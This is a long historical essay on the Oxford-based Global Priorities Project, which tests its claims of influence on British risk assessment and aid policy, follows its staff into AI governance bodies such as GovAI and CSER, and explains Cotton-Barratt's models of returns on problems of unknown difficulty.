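# The legacy of the Global Priorities Project: successor institutions, later careers and influence on AI policy

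## The Global Priorities Project, 2014 to 2017: its work, its claims of influence and its break-up

The Global Priorities Project (GPP) was a small research and policy team in Oxford, England, that worked from January 2014 until early 2017. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) ran it jointly. CEA is a charity that promotes effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to help others the most. FHI was an Oxford University institute that studied threats to humanity's long-term future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom directed it from 2005 until it closed in April 2024. GPP was separate from the similarly named Global Priorities Institute, a university institute for philosophy and economics that opened in January 2018.

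GPP did two kinds of work: prioritisation research, which compares how much good extra money or effort would do in very different fields, such as malaria treatment and pandemic planning, and policy advice to governments, mostly the British one. Grace recorded the founding plans in March 2014 in *Conversation with Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Global Priorities Project*. Cotton-Barratt, the lead researcher, planned to try many kinds of project and then keep whichever looked most valuable. The team had some access to moderately senior civil servants and wanted to find out how hard it was to get a good policy adopted. Cotton-Barratt also thought the long-run effects of decisions were very important, which is close to what people now call longtermism (the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority). But he worried that outsiders would dismiss the project if it emphasised the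 far future too much.

The team was very small. Cotton-Barratt gave it three-quarters of his time at the start. Sebastian Farquhar joined full time in January 2015, then halved his hours in July when he became CEA's executive director. Niel Bowerman contributed about two months of work and the summer interns eight. By its own count, the team did roughly 34 person-months of work over 2014 and 2015, with a little over a third of it on policy. So GPP had done about one person-year of policy work towards the changes in British government that it counted as its results by January 2016.

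The team set a budget of £217,000 for 2016. Farquhar told donors that only about £95,000 of that would pass through CEA's accounts. FHI would cover a significant part of the rest, and the team also expected to borrow a civil servant whose salary the state would partly pay.

### Work on artificial intelligence

GPP came to AI through its work on catastrophic risk. Its researchers wanted to compare preventing catastrophes with other good causes. They never managed this to their own satisfaction, but in trying they developed methods for comparing different kinds of catastrophe prevention. These methods helped them win a grant from the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, which gave $6.5 million to 37 researchers in its first round.

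In its proposal, the Global Priorities Project set out to model the marginal cost-effectiveness of AI safety work, meaning how much good the next pound or the next researcher would do. The answer depends on when human-level AI arrives, what design produces it and whether a better system quickly overtakes the first one. Direct work on safety problems is more cost-effective if human-level AI arrives soon, while theory and the training of researchers become more valuable if it is far off, because they have time to produce results. The model also had to allow for diminishing returns, and much of the work was estimating its parameters.

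GPP also turned the same thinking into a simpler product, an online calculator. Its launch post, *How much does work in AI safety help the world*, grew out of a conversation in which one of the two authors admitted having no good way to estimate the chance that joining the field would avert a catastrophe. The calculator adapted a rough method of Cotton-Barratt's so that visitors could make the estimate themselves. It drew around 1,800 views, half of them from the blog Slate Star Codex, when a typical GPP page drew 100 to 500.

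The team also worked on what people now call AI governance, the rules and institutions that shape how AI is built and used. It shared policy and strategy recommendations at a 2015 meeting on the state of AI safety. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Fundraising for 2017* says that in 2016 staff advised the Houses of Parliament and the White House science office on the long-term implications of AI. It adds that one recommendation, a standing body to monitor developments, was likely to be adopted, and that others had recommended it too. Because this was a forecast in a fundraising appeal, it is evidence that the team gave the advice but weak evidence that the advice had any influence.

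### The 2014 brief and the Chief Scientific Adviser's report

GPP's best-documented success in Whitehall began with *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), a ten-page policy brief from the Future of Humanity Institute. It covered synthetic biology, geoengineering, distributed manufacturing and artificial general intelligence (AI able to think and plan across all the domains that humans can). The brief argued that each might cause a global catastrophe, and that markets and governments would do too little about it. Protection against such a disaster benefits everyone, so no single country gains enough to pay for it. There is also no past event to learn from, and the future generations with most to lose cannot vote.

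They made a rough estimate of what this neglect costs. World output of $70 trillion a year, discounted at 3%, gives all future economic activity a present value of more than $2,000 trillion. Participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global risks had put the chance of a technological catastrophe within a century at above 10%, or about 0.1% a year. If a catastrophe destroyed a tenth of that value, insurance against it would be worth at least $200 billion a year. The inputs are uncertain, and the 10% comes from an informal poll, but the conclusion would hold even if the figure were considerably smaller. They also asked governments to include such risks in horizon-scanning exercises and risk registers, and to commission an independent review modelled on the Stern Review of climate change.

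The official result was *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (Beckstead and Ord, 2014), the tenth chapter of the evidence volume for that year's annual report by the Government Chief Scientific Adviser. Beckstead and Ord define an existential risk as one that threatens humanity's premature extinction or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. They were more careful about AI than the brief had been. They reported a survey in which the median researcher gave an 8% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome from human-level AI, then gave four reasons not to take such figures at face value, including that only 29 of 100 researchers had replied. They also described a 2009 panel of leading AI researchers who doubted the radical scenarios altogether. They asked only for deeper investigation and a place for long-term AI risk in government horizon scanning.

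The chapter is closely linked to the brief. Nick Beckstead and Toby Ord were two of the brief's seven authors, and some of its sentences reappear almost unchanged in the chapter, including a warning that rapid advances in AI could give a single country a decisive strategic advantage. GPP's staff said that the brief, which they had coordinated and which had circulated inside government, led to the invitation. Their statement is the only evidence that it did, but the dates are consistent with it. Grace noted in March 2014 that a draft was already circulating and that someone had asked for a stack of printed copies to hand out.

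GPP's contribution to this is harder to determine. Only Bowerman and Cotton-Barratt signed the brief as members of the project, and neither wrote the chapter. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who also signed the brief, co-wrote a case study in the chapter with Huw Price. Both gave Cambridge University as their affiliation, and Ó hÉigeartaigh worked there at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which predates GPP. Cotton-Barratt told Grace that some of the meetings would probably have taken place anyway under another project's name, and that the GPP label led to somewhat more of them. The government also did not adopt the chapter's views. According to a notice at the front of the volume, the contributions do not represent the policy of any government.

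### The National Risk Assessment

The British government keeps a national assessment of possible disasters, which officials score by likelihood and impact. GPP's staff thought parts of the method for scoring impact had no sound basis. They sent the responsible team a short document, met them, and then sent a second. *We are Seb Farquhar and Owen Cotton-Barratt from the Global Priorities Project* described the approach in early 2015 as learning what busy officials are struggling with, writing something very concise, and getting paper copies into their offices.

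By January 2016 the team was telling donors that the government had changed its method partly in response to the team's advice, which was to take account of the type of risk and to assess each risk separately from the country's preparedness for it. The team had been more cautious in an earlier, fuller statement, made while officials were finishing a review. Staff then understood that some changes went in the direction they had recommended, and believed they had been a good fraction of the voices pushing for them, although others had requested at least some of the same changes.

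Of the three claims, this is the most plausible case of GPP changing something that would otherwise have stayed the same, since few outsiders are likely to lobby over how a risk register is scored. It also has the least outside evidence, because the account of the contact, the changes and the connection between them all comes from GPP. The staff thought a better method could reorder the government's concerns and shift research money, but they did not name a risk that had moved.

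### The aid budget

The largest claim concerned overseas aid. GPP advised policy-makers that the Department for International Development (DFID) should spend more on research into neglected diseases and less on delivering existing treatments. Its reasoning used disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each equal to one year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. Published estimates suggested that research averted 10 to 100 DALYs per $1,000. The strictest World Health Organization threshold for a "highly cost-effective" programme was about 0.6 DALYs per $1,000. On these figures, research was roughly 15 to 150 times as cost-effective as a programme that just met the threshold.

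That ratio depends heavily on what the research money replaces. By GPP's own figures, the best direct charities, such as those handing out malaria nets, averted 10 to 20 DALYs per $1,000, which leaves research with a small advantage over them or none. The team replied that government aid as a whole is less effective than those charities. This is probably right, but the true ratio could lie almost anywhere between the results of the two comparisons. The staff also accepted that the shift might even have done net harm.

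In November 2015 the government published a new aid strategy. HM Treasury's *UK aid* (2015) announced two five-year funds, the £1 billion Ross Fund for products against infectious diseases and a £1.5 billion Global Challenges research fund. Together these add up to the £2.5 billion that GPP listed among its "tangible results" two months later. GPP described DFID as moving that sum from direct work into research on the diseases that cause the most suffering.

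The official papers support a smaller claim. *The Impact of UK Development Aid Research Spending* (Dupont, 2016) showed that the business department would run the £1.5 billion fund, which covered clean energy, farming, conflict and economic growth as well as health. Dupont counted about £1.5 billion of the total as health research, but he had to guess at the part not yet allocated. DFID's *Research Review* gives a narrower figure still. The department would keep spending around 3% of its budget on research and would add £357 million for infectious diseases through the Ross Fund.

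The timing also counts against a large role for GPP. According to HM Treasury, the governing party's 2015 manifesto had already promised a new programme to speed up vaccines and drugs for the deadliest infectious diseases. Some of the money also predated the strategy, as the Ross Fund absorbed work on drug resistance for which ministers had announced £195 million in March 2015. Early that year, Farquhar and Cotton-Barratt wrote that they were postponing outreach to British policy-makers until after the election on 7 May. If they kept to that plan, their advice arrived after the direction was set, though it could still have affected the size of the funds or the details.

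One outside author did use GPP's work. Dupont, writing for the think tank Policy Exchange, cited the project's estimate that research into major neglected tropical diseases cost about $71 per DALY averted, and used its method to calculate that the health money might save some 2.4 million lives. So people in Westminster read the analysis, but they used it to assess a decision the government had taken a year earlier.

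### The argument over credit

Donors' doubts became public in January 2016, when GPP appealed for the last £21,000 of its budget on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's discussion site. GPP mentioned in the appeal that it was one of several groups to have made similar recommendations, but a reader still objected to calling the £2.5 billion a tangible result, because very many groups had commented on DFID's plans and nobody had shown that GPP was responsible. In an earlier discussion, someone with knowledge of the aid world had remarked that fifty or more groups were in regular contact with the department, and that even 5% of the credit would be incredibly high for any one small organisation.

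Defenders of the project answered that policy decisions always have many causes. They argued that if advisers could count a result only after proving their exact share in it, working with governments would never look worthwhile. The objector had asked only for GPP's best estimate of its share, with the reasoning spelled out, and thought the £2.5 billion should not be relied on until there was one.

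Farquhar agreed that GPP had not done this alone, and that the team needed to assess its share of the credit to know whether such work was worth repeating. It did this by asking the officials it had advised how much the advice had mattered. The officials usually preferred that he not pass on their answers, which is understandable but meant that donors could not check them. Officials are also unlikely to tell a friendly adviser that his advice made no difference. When pressed for a number, Farquhar guessed that between 5 and 50 causally connected groups had made recommendations on the balance between research and direct work in global health, in either direction, and gave that range about 75% confidence.

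His stronger argument was that the share did not need to be large. By GPP's figures, the shift was worth the same as donating $1.5 billion to $30 billion to a top malaria charity, so even a very small share of it would do more good than giving the project's budget to that charity.

An illustration with much tamer numbers shows how the argument works. Suppose that each redirected pound did just 10% more good than before, and that a pound spent on GPP would otherwise have done as much good as an average pound of the old aid spending. The gain from moving £2.5 billion is then equivalent to £250 million of extra aid, and the share of credit at which GPP repays its budget is:

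£217,000 ÷ (£2,500,000,000 × 0.10) ≈ 0.09%

The £217,000 is the budget for 2016, the year after the decision, used here as a typical year's budget. The project needed about one chance in 1,150, or 0.09%, of having caused the whole decision. Counting only the £1.5 billion that Dupont classed as health research raises this to 0.14%, and counting only DFID's additional £357 million raises it to 0.6%. If GPP's donors would otherwise have given to a charity ten times as good as average aid, each of these percentages is ten times higher.

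On most assumptions, then, GPP needed so small a share of the credit that its work looks like a reasonable bet for a donor, but the calculation doesn't show how much credit it deserves for the £2.5 billion. If ministers would have set up the same funds at the same size without the project, its counterfactual share was zero, however good its advice. If a memo from GPP helped one official to defend a slightly larger figure, the share could have been well above 0.09%. The public record would be the same in either case, a recommendation followed by an announcement. Dividing the credit equally among Farquhar's 5 to 50 groups would give each of them 2% to 20%, but there is no reason to think that a team of two or three people had as much influence as the World Bank or the Gates Foundation, and some of the groups in his range were arguing the other way.

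### Merger and division

GPP stopped being a separate team in July 2016. Until then CEA had consisted of five largely autonomous teams. William MacAskill, a co-founder of CEA and another author of the 2014 brief, announced in *Some organisational changes at the Centre for Effective Altruism* (2016) that four of them, including GPP, would merge under his management. The fifth, the careers charity 80,000 Hours, stayed independent. His reasons had little to do with GPP itself. Outsiders already treated CEA as one organisation, two of the teams were both trying to support local groups, and joint decisions went through a slow committee of team leaders.

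The merger nonetheless split GPP into two teams inside a new Special Projects Division. Farquhar continued the policy work with Ord, while a "fundamentals" team took over the research on priorities. MacAskill thought it reasonably likely that CEA would drop the GPP name. The staff had been considering such a split since 2015, when they wrote that the two kinds of work did not have to share an organisation.

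In its 2016 year-end review, part of its 2017 fundraising document, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) gave three reasons for not expanding the policy work. It was unclear how to scale the work up, CEA might be the wrong organisation to do some of it, and staff could get most of the value by waiting for unusually good opportunities. CEA put the chance of expansion over the following year at 40%, and left room to change its mind if the right person or opening appeared. In the same document's list of mistakes, CEA admitted more bluntly that GPP had been "insufficiently focused", with fragmented attention and an unclear medium-term path. In early 2015 Farquhar and Cotton-Barratt had planned to test different models for about six months and then settle on the most effective, but it seems they never settled on one. In 2016 alone, the team's output ranged from a report on global catastrophic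 risks, which newspapers covered widely, to advice for DFID on choosing projects and a paper on insurance against laboratory-made pandemics.

The final division took place over the following weeks. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA update, January 2017* (2017) reported that Farquhar was "moving across the hall" to FHI to continue his policy work, just as he was launching a report on existential risk for the Finnish foreign ministry. *CEA update, February 2017* (2017) then announced the end of the Special Projects Division. Policy work on existential and technological risks went to FHI, and the planned academic institute that became the Global Priorities Institute moved fully into the university. CEA closed its advisory service for wealthy donors and passed some of that work to the charity Founders Pledge.

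*CEA's 2017 review and 2018 plans* later described FHI as "a more natural home" for the policy work. FHI had been a partner in GPP from the beginning and had paid part of its costs, so the move transferred shared work to one of its two existing partners. The fundamentals team kept CEA's sponsorship but began to work independently, alongside FHI and the new institute. It had two full-time researchers, Stefan Schubert and the former GPP intern Max Dalton, and one part-time researcher, Ben Garfinkel. Cotton-Barratt joined them part time to direct the research.

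## Policy work after 2017: the Future of Humanity Institute, Cambridge and UK policy groups

### The report for Finland

GPP's last policy work under its own name was *Existential Risk* (2017), a report on what diplomats could do about threats to humanity's survival. Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs paid for it. Farquhar was the lead author, and Cotton-Barratt, Schubert, John Halstead, Haydn Belfield and FHI's Andrew Snyder-Beattie were co-authors. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism, Farquhar launched the report at the Finnish embassy in London.

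The team started with 107 proposals from its own brainstorming, a workshop at the Oxford Martin School in February 2016, and a joint session that June between FHI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. It removed duplicates and ideas that were too vague to act on, that only one actor could carry out, or that were of little use to the international community. Each member then scored the remaining proposals on how hard they would be to implement, how much good they would do and how many resources each already had. The team kept the 15 best, plus two that had narrowly missed the cut but represented types of proposal that would otherwise have been left out. Closer study reduced the 17 to six, and advice from specialists helped reduce the six to three.

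One of the three was to develop rules for research into solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight back into space. If a war or pandemic halted a large programme for more than a few months, temperatures would rise very fast. The field received only about $11 million in 2013, so the authors thought a little political work could have a large effect. They took no position on rules for deployment, because experts disagreed about whether it was too early, and they accepted that even discussing the technology might weaken the will to cut emissions.

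They also wanted international exercises for severe engineered pandemics. Most existing plans were national or regional and dealt with natural outbreaks. The few that covered deliberate attacks tended to assume known diseases such as plague and smallpox. An earlier exercise, on smallpox, had helped persuade the US government in 2002 to buy enough vaccine for every citizen.

The remaining recommendation was to build international attention to existential risk through UN statements, courses for diplomats, political representatives for future generations and perhaps a UN office. The paper acknowledged that every one of these steps could succeed "and yet lead to no tangible results".

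The report discusses AI in its section on risks but makes no recommendation specific to it. It cites a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040, and warns that a superintelligent system could destabilise international politics or cause grave harm by accident. None of the eight rejected ideas in the summary box is about AI, and neither is any proposal in the later rounds, although some general proposals, such as a forecasting body or support for whistleblowers, would have covered it. The original 107 ideas, which the report does not print in full, may have included AI proposals. If so, the rule against ideas meant mainly for one research community could have removed them, but this is a guess. GPP's staff had advised Parliament and the White House on AI only the year before, so lack of interest does not explain the omission. Without an AI recommendation,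 the project's last policy report is unlikely to be the origin of later AI policy.

### Farquhar's year at FHI

The Future of Humanity Institute (2017) announced in its first update of the year that GPP's policy work "has now joined FHI". Cotton-Barratt and Ord were already doing research there, so the move mostly involved Farquhar and his projects.

The Finnish work is the clearest case of a GPP project that continued. The Future of Humanity Institute's *FHI Quarterly Update (July 2017)* reports that Farquhar and the Finnish government were drafting a white paper in three working groups, on pandemic preparedness, awareness of existential risk and geoengineering. These topics match the three recommendations exactly. The update mentions no decision by Finland, so it shows that the government stayed interested but not that the advice changed anything.

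Some of the work on biological risk also continued. In *The Future of Humanity Institute Releases Three Papers on Biorisks*, Conn (2017) reported that Farquhar and Cotton-Barratt had worked with two FHI colleagues on papers about the cost-effectiveness of reducing such risks and how funders should treat dangerous research. GPP had already written about insurance against laboratory-made pandemics, and one of the 17 shortlisted ideas for Finland was to include the expected cost to society in the price of risky experiments.

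On AI, Farquhar published an overview of spending on safety research, which found slow growth in work on strategy. He also attended a workshop on the misuse of AI and contributed to a technical report on AI and security. According to the July update, he was leaving to start a doctorate but expected to keep collaborating closely. FHI had employed him to lead GPP's old policy programme for well under a year, and the update named no replacement.

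### The Centre for the Governance of AI

FHI's large programme on AI governance had a different origin. Anders Sandberg, a long-serving researcher at the institute, wrote its history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), when it closed. He writes that AI had been a major focus since the institute's earliest days. It became a core part of the research after Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009 and the chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). By 2016, before GPP's policy work arrived, FHI had a research centre on AI strategy and was a partner in another, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence.

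Allan Dafoe was a professor at Yale who, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Allan Dafoe*, worked on peace between great powers. He moved from Yale to FHI in 2017 and set up its Governance of AI Program, which became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in 2018. A footnote to GovAI's *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit* traces the organisation through that programme to a research group at Yale in 2016, a lineage that does not include GPP.

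Dafoe published a research agenda for the field in 2018, and Jeffrey Ding wrote a study of China's AI capabilities that corrected several common beliefs about the country's competition with the United States. The group grew into FHI's largest team. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy helped pay for FHI's expansion, with £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018.

GovAI left the university in 2021. Sandberg writes that it wanted to escape the restrictions of the philosophy faculty. GovAI said at the time that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had offered Dafoe a senior post, that the university would not let him hold both jobs, and that the centre's Oxford status depended on his own. The two accounts are compatible, since GovAI added that it had already been considering becoming a non-profit, partly because the administrative burden would be much lower.

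Ben Garfinkel, who now runs GovAI, is its nearest personal link to GPP. He studied physics, mathematics and philosophy at Yale. The Finnish report thanks him for his comments, and in 2017 he worked part time for the CEA team that had inherited GPP's prioritisation research, but nothing in his record shows that he was a member of GPP itself. A photograph in Sandberg's history shows him with Dafoe's group in the year it launched. GovAI's *Ben Garfinkel* lists his research interests as the security implications of AI, the causes of war and the difficulty of forecasting technological risks, which are closer to Dafoe's field than to the comparison of charities and aid programmes.

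Garfinkel did not take full charge at once. The 2021 plan was for Dafoe to stay on as a co-leader. GovAI dates Garfinkel's directorship from that year, but Moorhouse and Righetti (2023) still introduced him as acting director in May 2023, in *#63*, an episode of their podcast. He is now executive director. GovAI's *Team* page also lists a John Halstead as director of research. Halstead is probably the second author of the Finnish report, which would make him a stronger link to GPP than Garfinkel, but he joined GovAI's research staff years after the project ended.

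GovAI is now much larger than GPP ever was. Garfinkel reported in GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that the research team had grown from 11 to 17 people in a year and that 74 people had taken its full-time fellowships. The year's work included a history of British AI regulation that proposed a flexible regulator for advanced AI, and a study that found language models had already passed capability thresholds that experts did not expect them to reach until after 2030.

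### The Malicious Use report and the Cambridge centre

Former GPP staff contributed more directly to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an early landmark of AI governance published in February 2018. The report came out of a workshop in early 2017, where FHI, CSER and the Leverhulme Centre brought together more than 30 experts to discuss how criminals, terrorists and governments might misuse AI. Miles Brundage of FHI co-chaired the workshop and led the report with Shahar Avin of CSER. Farquhar and Belfield were among the report's 26 authors, as was Garfinkel.

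The report made four main recommendations. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers to investigate and prevent misuse. Researchers should take seriously the possible misuse of their work and let that affect what they study and publish. The field should borrow good practice from areas with longer experience of the problem, such as computer security. The discussion should also include a wider range of experts and affected groups. The field was young in 2018, but by late 2026 much of this agenda has become routine, with governments testing models and criminals using AI agents in cyberattacks.

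Two of the report's 26 authors had worked for GPP, and neither led the work. The workshop also took place after the project had broken up. The report is therefore better described as an achievement of former GPP employees than of GPP itself.

CSER was not a successor to the project either. It dates from 2012, and its founding executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had been an administrator at FHI. Sandberg calls CSER and FHI "sibling institutes". GPP collaborated with CSER, most visibly in the joint session that supplied ideas for Finland.

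Belfield worked for a Labour member of the shadow cabinet before becoming a policy associate at GPP and, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), the first development director of CEA. The University of Oxford's *Haydn Belfield* page lists him as a research associate and academic project manager at CSER since January 2017, and as a doctoral candidate in international relations at Oxford. He has advised the British, American and Singaporean governments, and most of his research is on AI and security. CSER tripled in size during his time there, and he later announced Matthew Connelly as its new director.

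GPP's contribution to this is harder to judge. The project gave him experience of policy work on existential risk just before he moved to Cambridge. But in an interview with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), he traced his interest to 2003, when his parents gave him *Our Final Century* by Martin Rees, later one of CSER's founders. With that interest and a background in Westminster, he might well have reached CSER without GPP.

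### FHI's closure and its record in policy

In 2020, the philosophy faculty stopped FHI from raising money or hiring. In late 2023 it decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg blames "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", but he also admits that FHI put too little effort into university politics. Former staff disagreed about the cause when Pablo (2024) shared the history on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*. Carrick Flynn, who once needed 308 emails to get a small approved grant into FHI's account, wrote that Oxford had killed the institute. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought Bostrom's poor handling of the faculty was probably the biggest single cause.

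Sandberg's history lists many policy successes. Eight staff members, including Bostrom, Ord, Dafoe and Cotton-Barratt, gave presentations to the UK parliament. Ord advised the UN Secretary-General's office, and the prime minister quoted his book *The Precipice* in a speech to the UN General Assembly. Several junior researchers went on secondment to government. These are better evidence of access than of changed decisions, and Sandberg himself says his history is neither complete nor unbiased.

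Most of the list also has little to do with GPP. Of the eight presenters, only Cotton-Barratt had been on GPP's core staff, although Ord had signed its 2014 brief and shared its policy work after the merger. The history does list the brief, the Chief Scientific Adviser's chapter and the Finnish report as FHI policy work. That is reasonable because GPP was a joint project, but adding up the two organisations' achievements would count these documents twice.

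### British groups with similar aims

Several bodies in Westminster later took up the same subjects, and the evidence for a connection to GPP differs from one to the next.

The link to GPP is strongest for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank. In June 2021 it published *Future Proof* (Ord and Mercer, 2021), a report on Britain's preparedness for extreme risks. The lead authors were Ord and Angus Mercer, the think tank's chief executive and a research affiliate of CSER. The other nine included Belfield, as well as Jade Leung and Markus Anderljung from the AI governance group. According to Sandberg, who counts FHI as a co-author, the Paymaster General mentioned the report favourably in a speech. One former GPP employee and one close associate therefore helped to write the report, four years after the project ended. This overlap of people is documented, but it does not show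 that GPP passed on a project or helped to found the think tank.

The All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, an informal group of MPs and peers, grew out of work by Cambridge students with support from CSER. The Finnish report had recommended political representation for future generations, but this does not show that it influenced the group, because the idea was already old. The report cited academic proposals going back to 1983, and Finland already had a parliamentary committee for the future. The personal link between the report and the group is also indirect. Sam Hilton, who ran the group's secretariat, wrote evidence with Belfield and Bostrom on the government's plans for a new research agency, and also co-wrote *Future Proof*.

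In 2021 a House of Lords committee held an inquiry into how the government assesses and plans for extreme risks, and researchers from the Oxford and Cambridge centres gave evidence. The inquiry covered the national risk assessment, whose scoring GPP had tried to change in 2015, but the pandemic was a far more obvious reason for the Lords' interest than GPP's memos.

The UK's AI Safety Institute matters most for AI policy. The government set it up in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Its documented connection is with GovAI, which lists contributions to the institute's research programmes among its results and says that some of its alumni have worked there. Leung became the institute's chief technology officer. GPP could be connected to the institute only through GovAI, which Dafoe built separately. The institute resembles the standing body that GPP and others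 recommended in 2016, but ministers acted only seven years later, after ChatGPT had made AI a concern for governments worldwide.

### Objections to the network's influence

By 2023 some journalists and researchers thought these circles had too much influence. That September, Laurie Clarke reported in Politico on how people linked to effective altruism had influenced Rishi Sunak's plans for AI. Critics objected that ministers were listening to a narrow group with unusual views about human extinction and neglecting present harms such as discrimination and job losses. The usual reply is that governments can deal with both, and that ministers who wanted advice on advanced AI would naturally turn to people who had studied it for years.

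The reply is fair but limited, and the record partly supports the complaint about narrowness. *Future Proof* had authors from the think tank, FHI, CSER and the AI governance group. A minister who consulted all four would have heard from people who often wrote together, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement among four unconnected bodies. In his personal reflections, Sandberg similarly worried that FHI might have developed a shared model of the world that needed more constant challenge, and he hoped for more organisations that did not think alike. The field is less concentrated now. GovAI's hundreds of alumni have worked in government, AI companies and think tanks as different as the Tony Blair Institute and the Heritage Foundation, though that spread also increases the reach of one training programme.

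When GovAI announced its plans in 2021, a reader objected that a DeepMind employee who helped to lead an organisation studying the regulation of AI companies would have a severe conflict of interest. GovAI answered that its policy work had seldom taken sides on whether there should be more or less regulation. It had not yet decided how to manage conflicts of interest, but thought people with a clear conflict would probably stand aside from the decision. It was also aiming for a board without a majority from industry, policy or academia. GovAI's later rules gave Garfinkel the final say and made Dafoe chair of an advisory board whose recommendations were not binding. Dafoe lost formal control but kept the influence of a founder who chaired the board and worked for one of the companies that GovAI studied.

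## Prioritisation research after 2017: the Global Priorities Institute and Owen Cotton-Barratt

### Problems of unknown difficulty

The Global Priorities Project's main contribution on method came from *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, a 2014 essay by Cotton-Barratt. It gave funders a simple way to think about whether to put more money into problems when nobody could estimate the cost of solving them, even to within a factor of ten. Building an economical fusion reactor and building a machine more intelligent than any person were two such problems. A charity can estimate the cost of a million malaria nets, by contrast, because other charities have handed out nets before.

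Cotton-Barratt assumes that each problem has a fixed difficulty, which is the total spending needed to solve it, and that spending less achieves nothing. Since we do not know this amount, we have to assign probabilities to a range of possible amounts. His model is for cases where we know so little that no tenfold range (£10 million to £100 million, say) has more than about a 30% chance of containing the true cost.

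Someone that ignorant has little reason to think one tenfold range likelier than the next. So he spreads the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, from the lowest plausible cost x to the highest plausible cost y. The chance of success by the time spending reaches z is then:

ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x)

Take a problem that might cost anything from £1 million to £10 billion. That is four tenfold steps with a 25% chance each, so the example meets his condition. An extra £10 million then adds very different amounts depending on how much funders have already committed:

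- From £10 million to £20 million: ln 2 ÷ ln 10,000 ≈ 7.5 percentage points
- From £100 million to £110 million: ln 1.1 ÷ ln 10,000 ≈ 1 percentage point

Every doubling of total spending adds the same 7.5 points, whether it costs £1 million or £5 billion. In the model, a pound therefore adds more points when it goes to a neglected problem, where doubling the spending costs less.

These are the chances before anyone starts. If funders have already spent £100 million without success, they know the problem costs more than that to solve, and the chance that the next £10 million solves it rises from 1% to about 2%. If they have spent only £10 million without success, the chance for the next £10 million is 10%, so the earlier money is still about five times as likely to solve the problem.

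Cotton-Barratt compared this with a Pareto distribution, a long-tailed curve that two other researchers had proposed for modelling the difficulty of building general AI. In both models, the value of the next pound is roughly inversely proportional to the total already spent. He preferred his own model partly because it requires only an estimate of the highest plausible cost, which people can guess more easily than the shape of a tail.

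The model fails when we know more about a problem than it takes into account. If part of a job is routine and certain to cost £1 billion, no smaller sum can finish it. If a slow but reliable method exists at a known price, much of the probability should be concentrated at that price. Some problems also have no solution at any cost. The formula also gives only the chance of success, not the benefit of paying now. If other people would have paid for the same work five years later, that benefit is having the answer five years earlier, which may be worth much less than the answer itself.

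### From single problems to whole fields

Funders usually support a whole field rather than a single problem, and in a companion essay Cotton-Barratt argued for a "law of logarithmic returns" at that level. For example, a field might have ten problems that cost about £1 million each to solve, ten that cost £10 million and ten that cost £100 million, with the hard ones no more useful than the easy ones. If researchers start with the easiest, the first ten cost £10 million in total, the next ten £100 million and the last ten £1 billion. Each batch does the same amount of good, so each tenfold increase in spending buys roughly the same benefit.

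He tested this on a spreadsheet with 100 equally useful problems, each 5% harder than the one before. Researchers in this model don't know which problems are easy, so they work on all of them at once. The law predicts that the next unit of effort will be worth a fifth as much after 1,000 units as after 200. In the spreadsheet, it was worth about a quarter as much. The law was less accurate between 1,000 and 2,000 units, where the value of extra effort should have halved but fell only by a factor of 1.4, because few problems remained by then. With 200 problems, it fell by a factor of 1.9, close to the predicted 2.

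So the law works best in the middle of a field's life. It also assumes that no single discovery is far more valuable than the rest. That may not hold for AI safety, where one technical breakthrough might matter more than everything else in the field.

The model was soon linked to the movement's standard method for choosing causes, which multiplies a problem's scale, its neglectedness and its tractability (how much progress extra resources would bring). In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt (2014) derived a formula for the benefit per dollar that closely resembles this method and defines tractability mathematically. In *Project overview*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) then applied the models to medical research and found that work on neglected diseases was highly cost-effective if well targeted, which was much the same advice GPP was giving DFID.

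A later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, assumes logarithmic returns throughout and defines tractability as the share of a problem that doubling its resources would be expected to solve. It argues that a cause 300 times larger than another could be 100 times less tractable only if the small cause were unusually tractable, returns were far from logarithmic, or the large cause had no workable plan at all. People sometimes defend a small cause by saying that there might be such a gap, which the post argues is a much stronger claim than it sounds.

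Under Cotton-Barratt's formula, doubling the resources spent on a problem adds 15 percentage points to the chance of success if the problem's cost is uncertain by a factor of 100, and 3 points if it is uncertain by a factor of 10 billion. Even this enormous difference in uncertainty changes tractability only fivefold, so most of the difference between causes must come from their scale and from how much others already spend on them.

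Economists had assumed diminishing returns long before GPP, and logarithmic curves are common in their models. GPP's contribution was an argument for using one when we know almost nothing about a problem's cost.

### The Oxford Institute for Effective Altruism

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) studied many of the same questions as GPP but did not grow out of it. When MacAskill announced CEA's merger in July 2016, he listed a planned Oxford Institute for Effective Altruism separately from the teams that would continue GPP's work. The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves would direct the institute's research, and Michelle Hutchinson would run its operations. Until then, Hutchinson had led Giving What We Can, the CEA team that asks people to pledge a tenth of their income to charity.

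The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) named Greaves and MacAskill as the institute's founders. CEA housed the institute while it applied for grants and paid its first two employees, Hutchinson and Jon Courtney. A small first grant then allowed it to move into the university.

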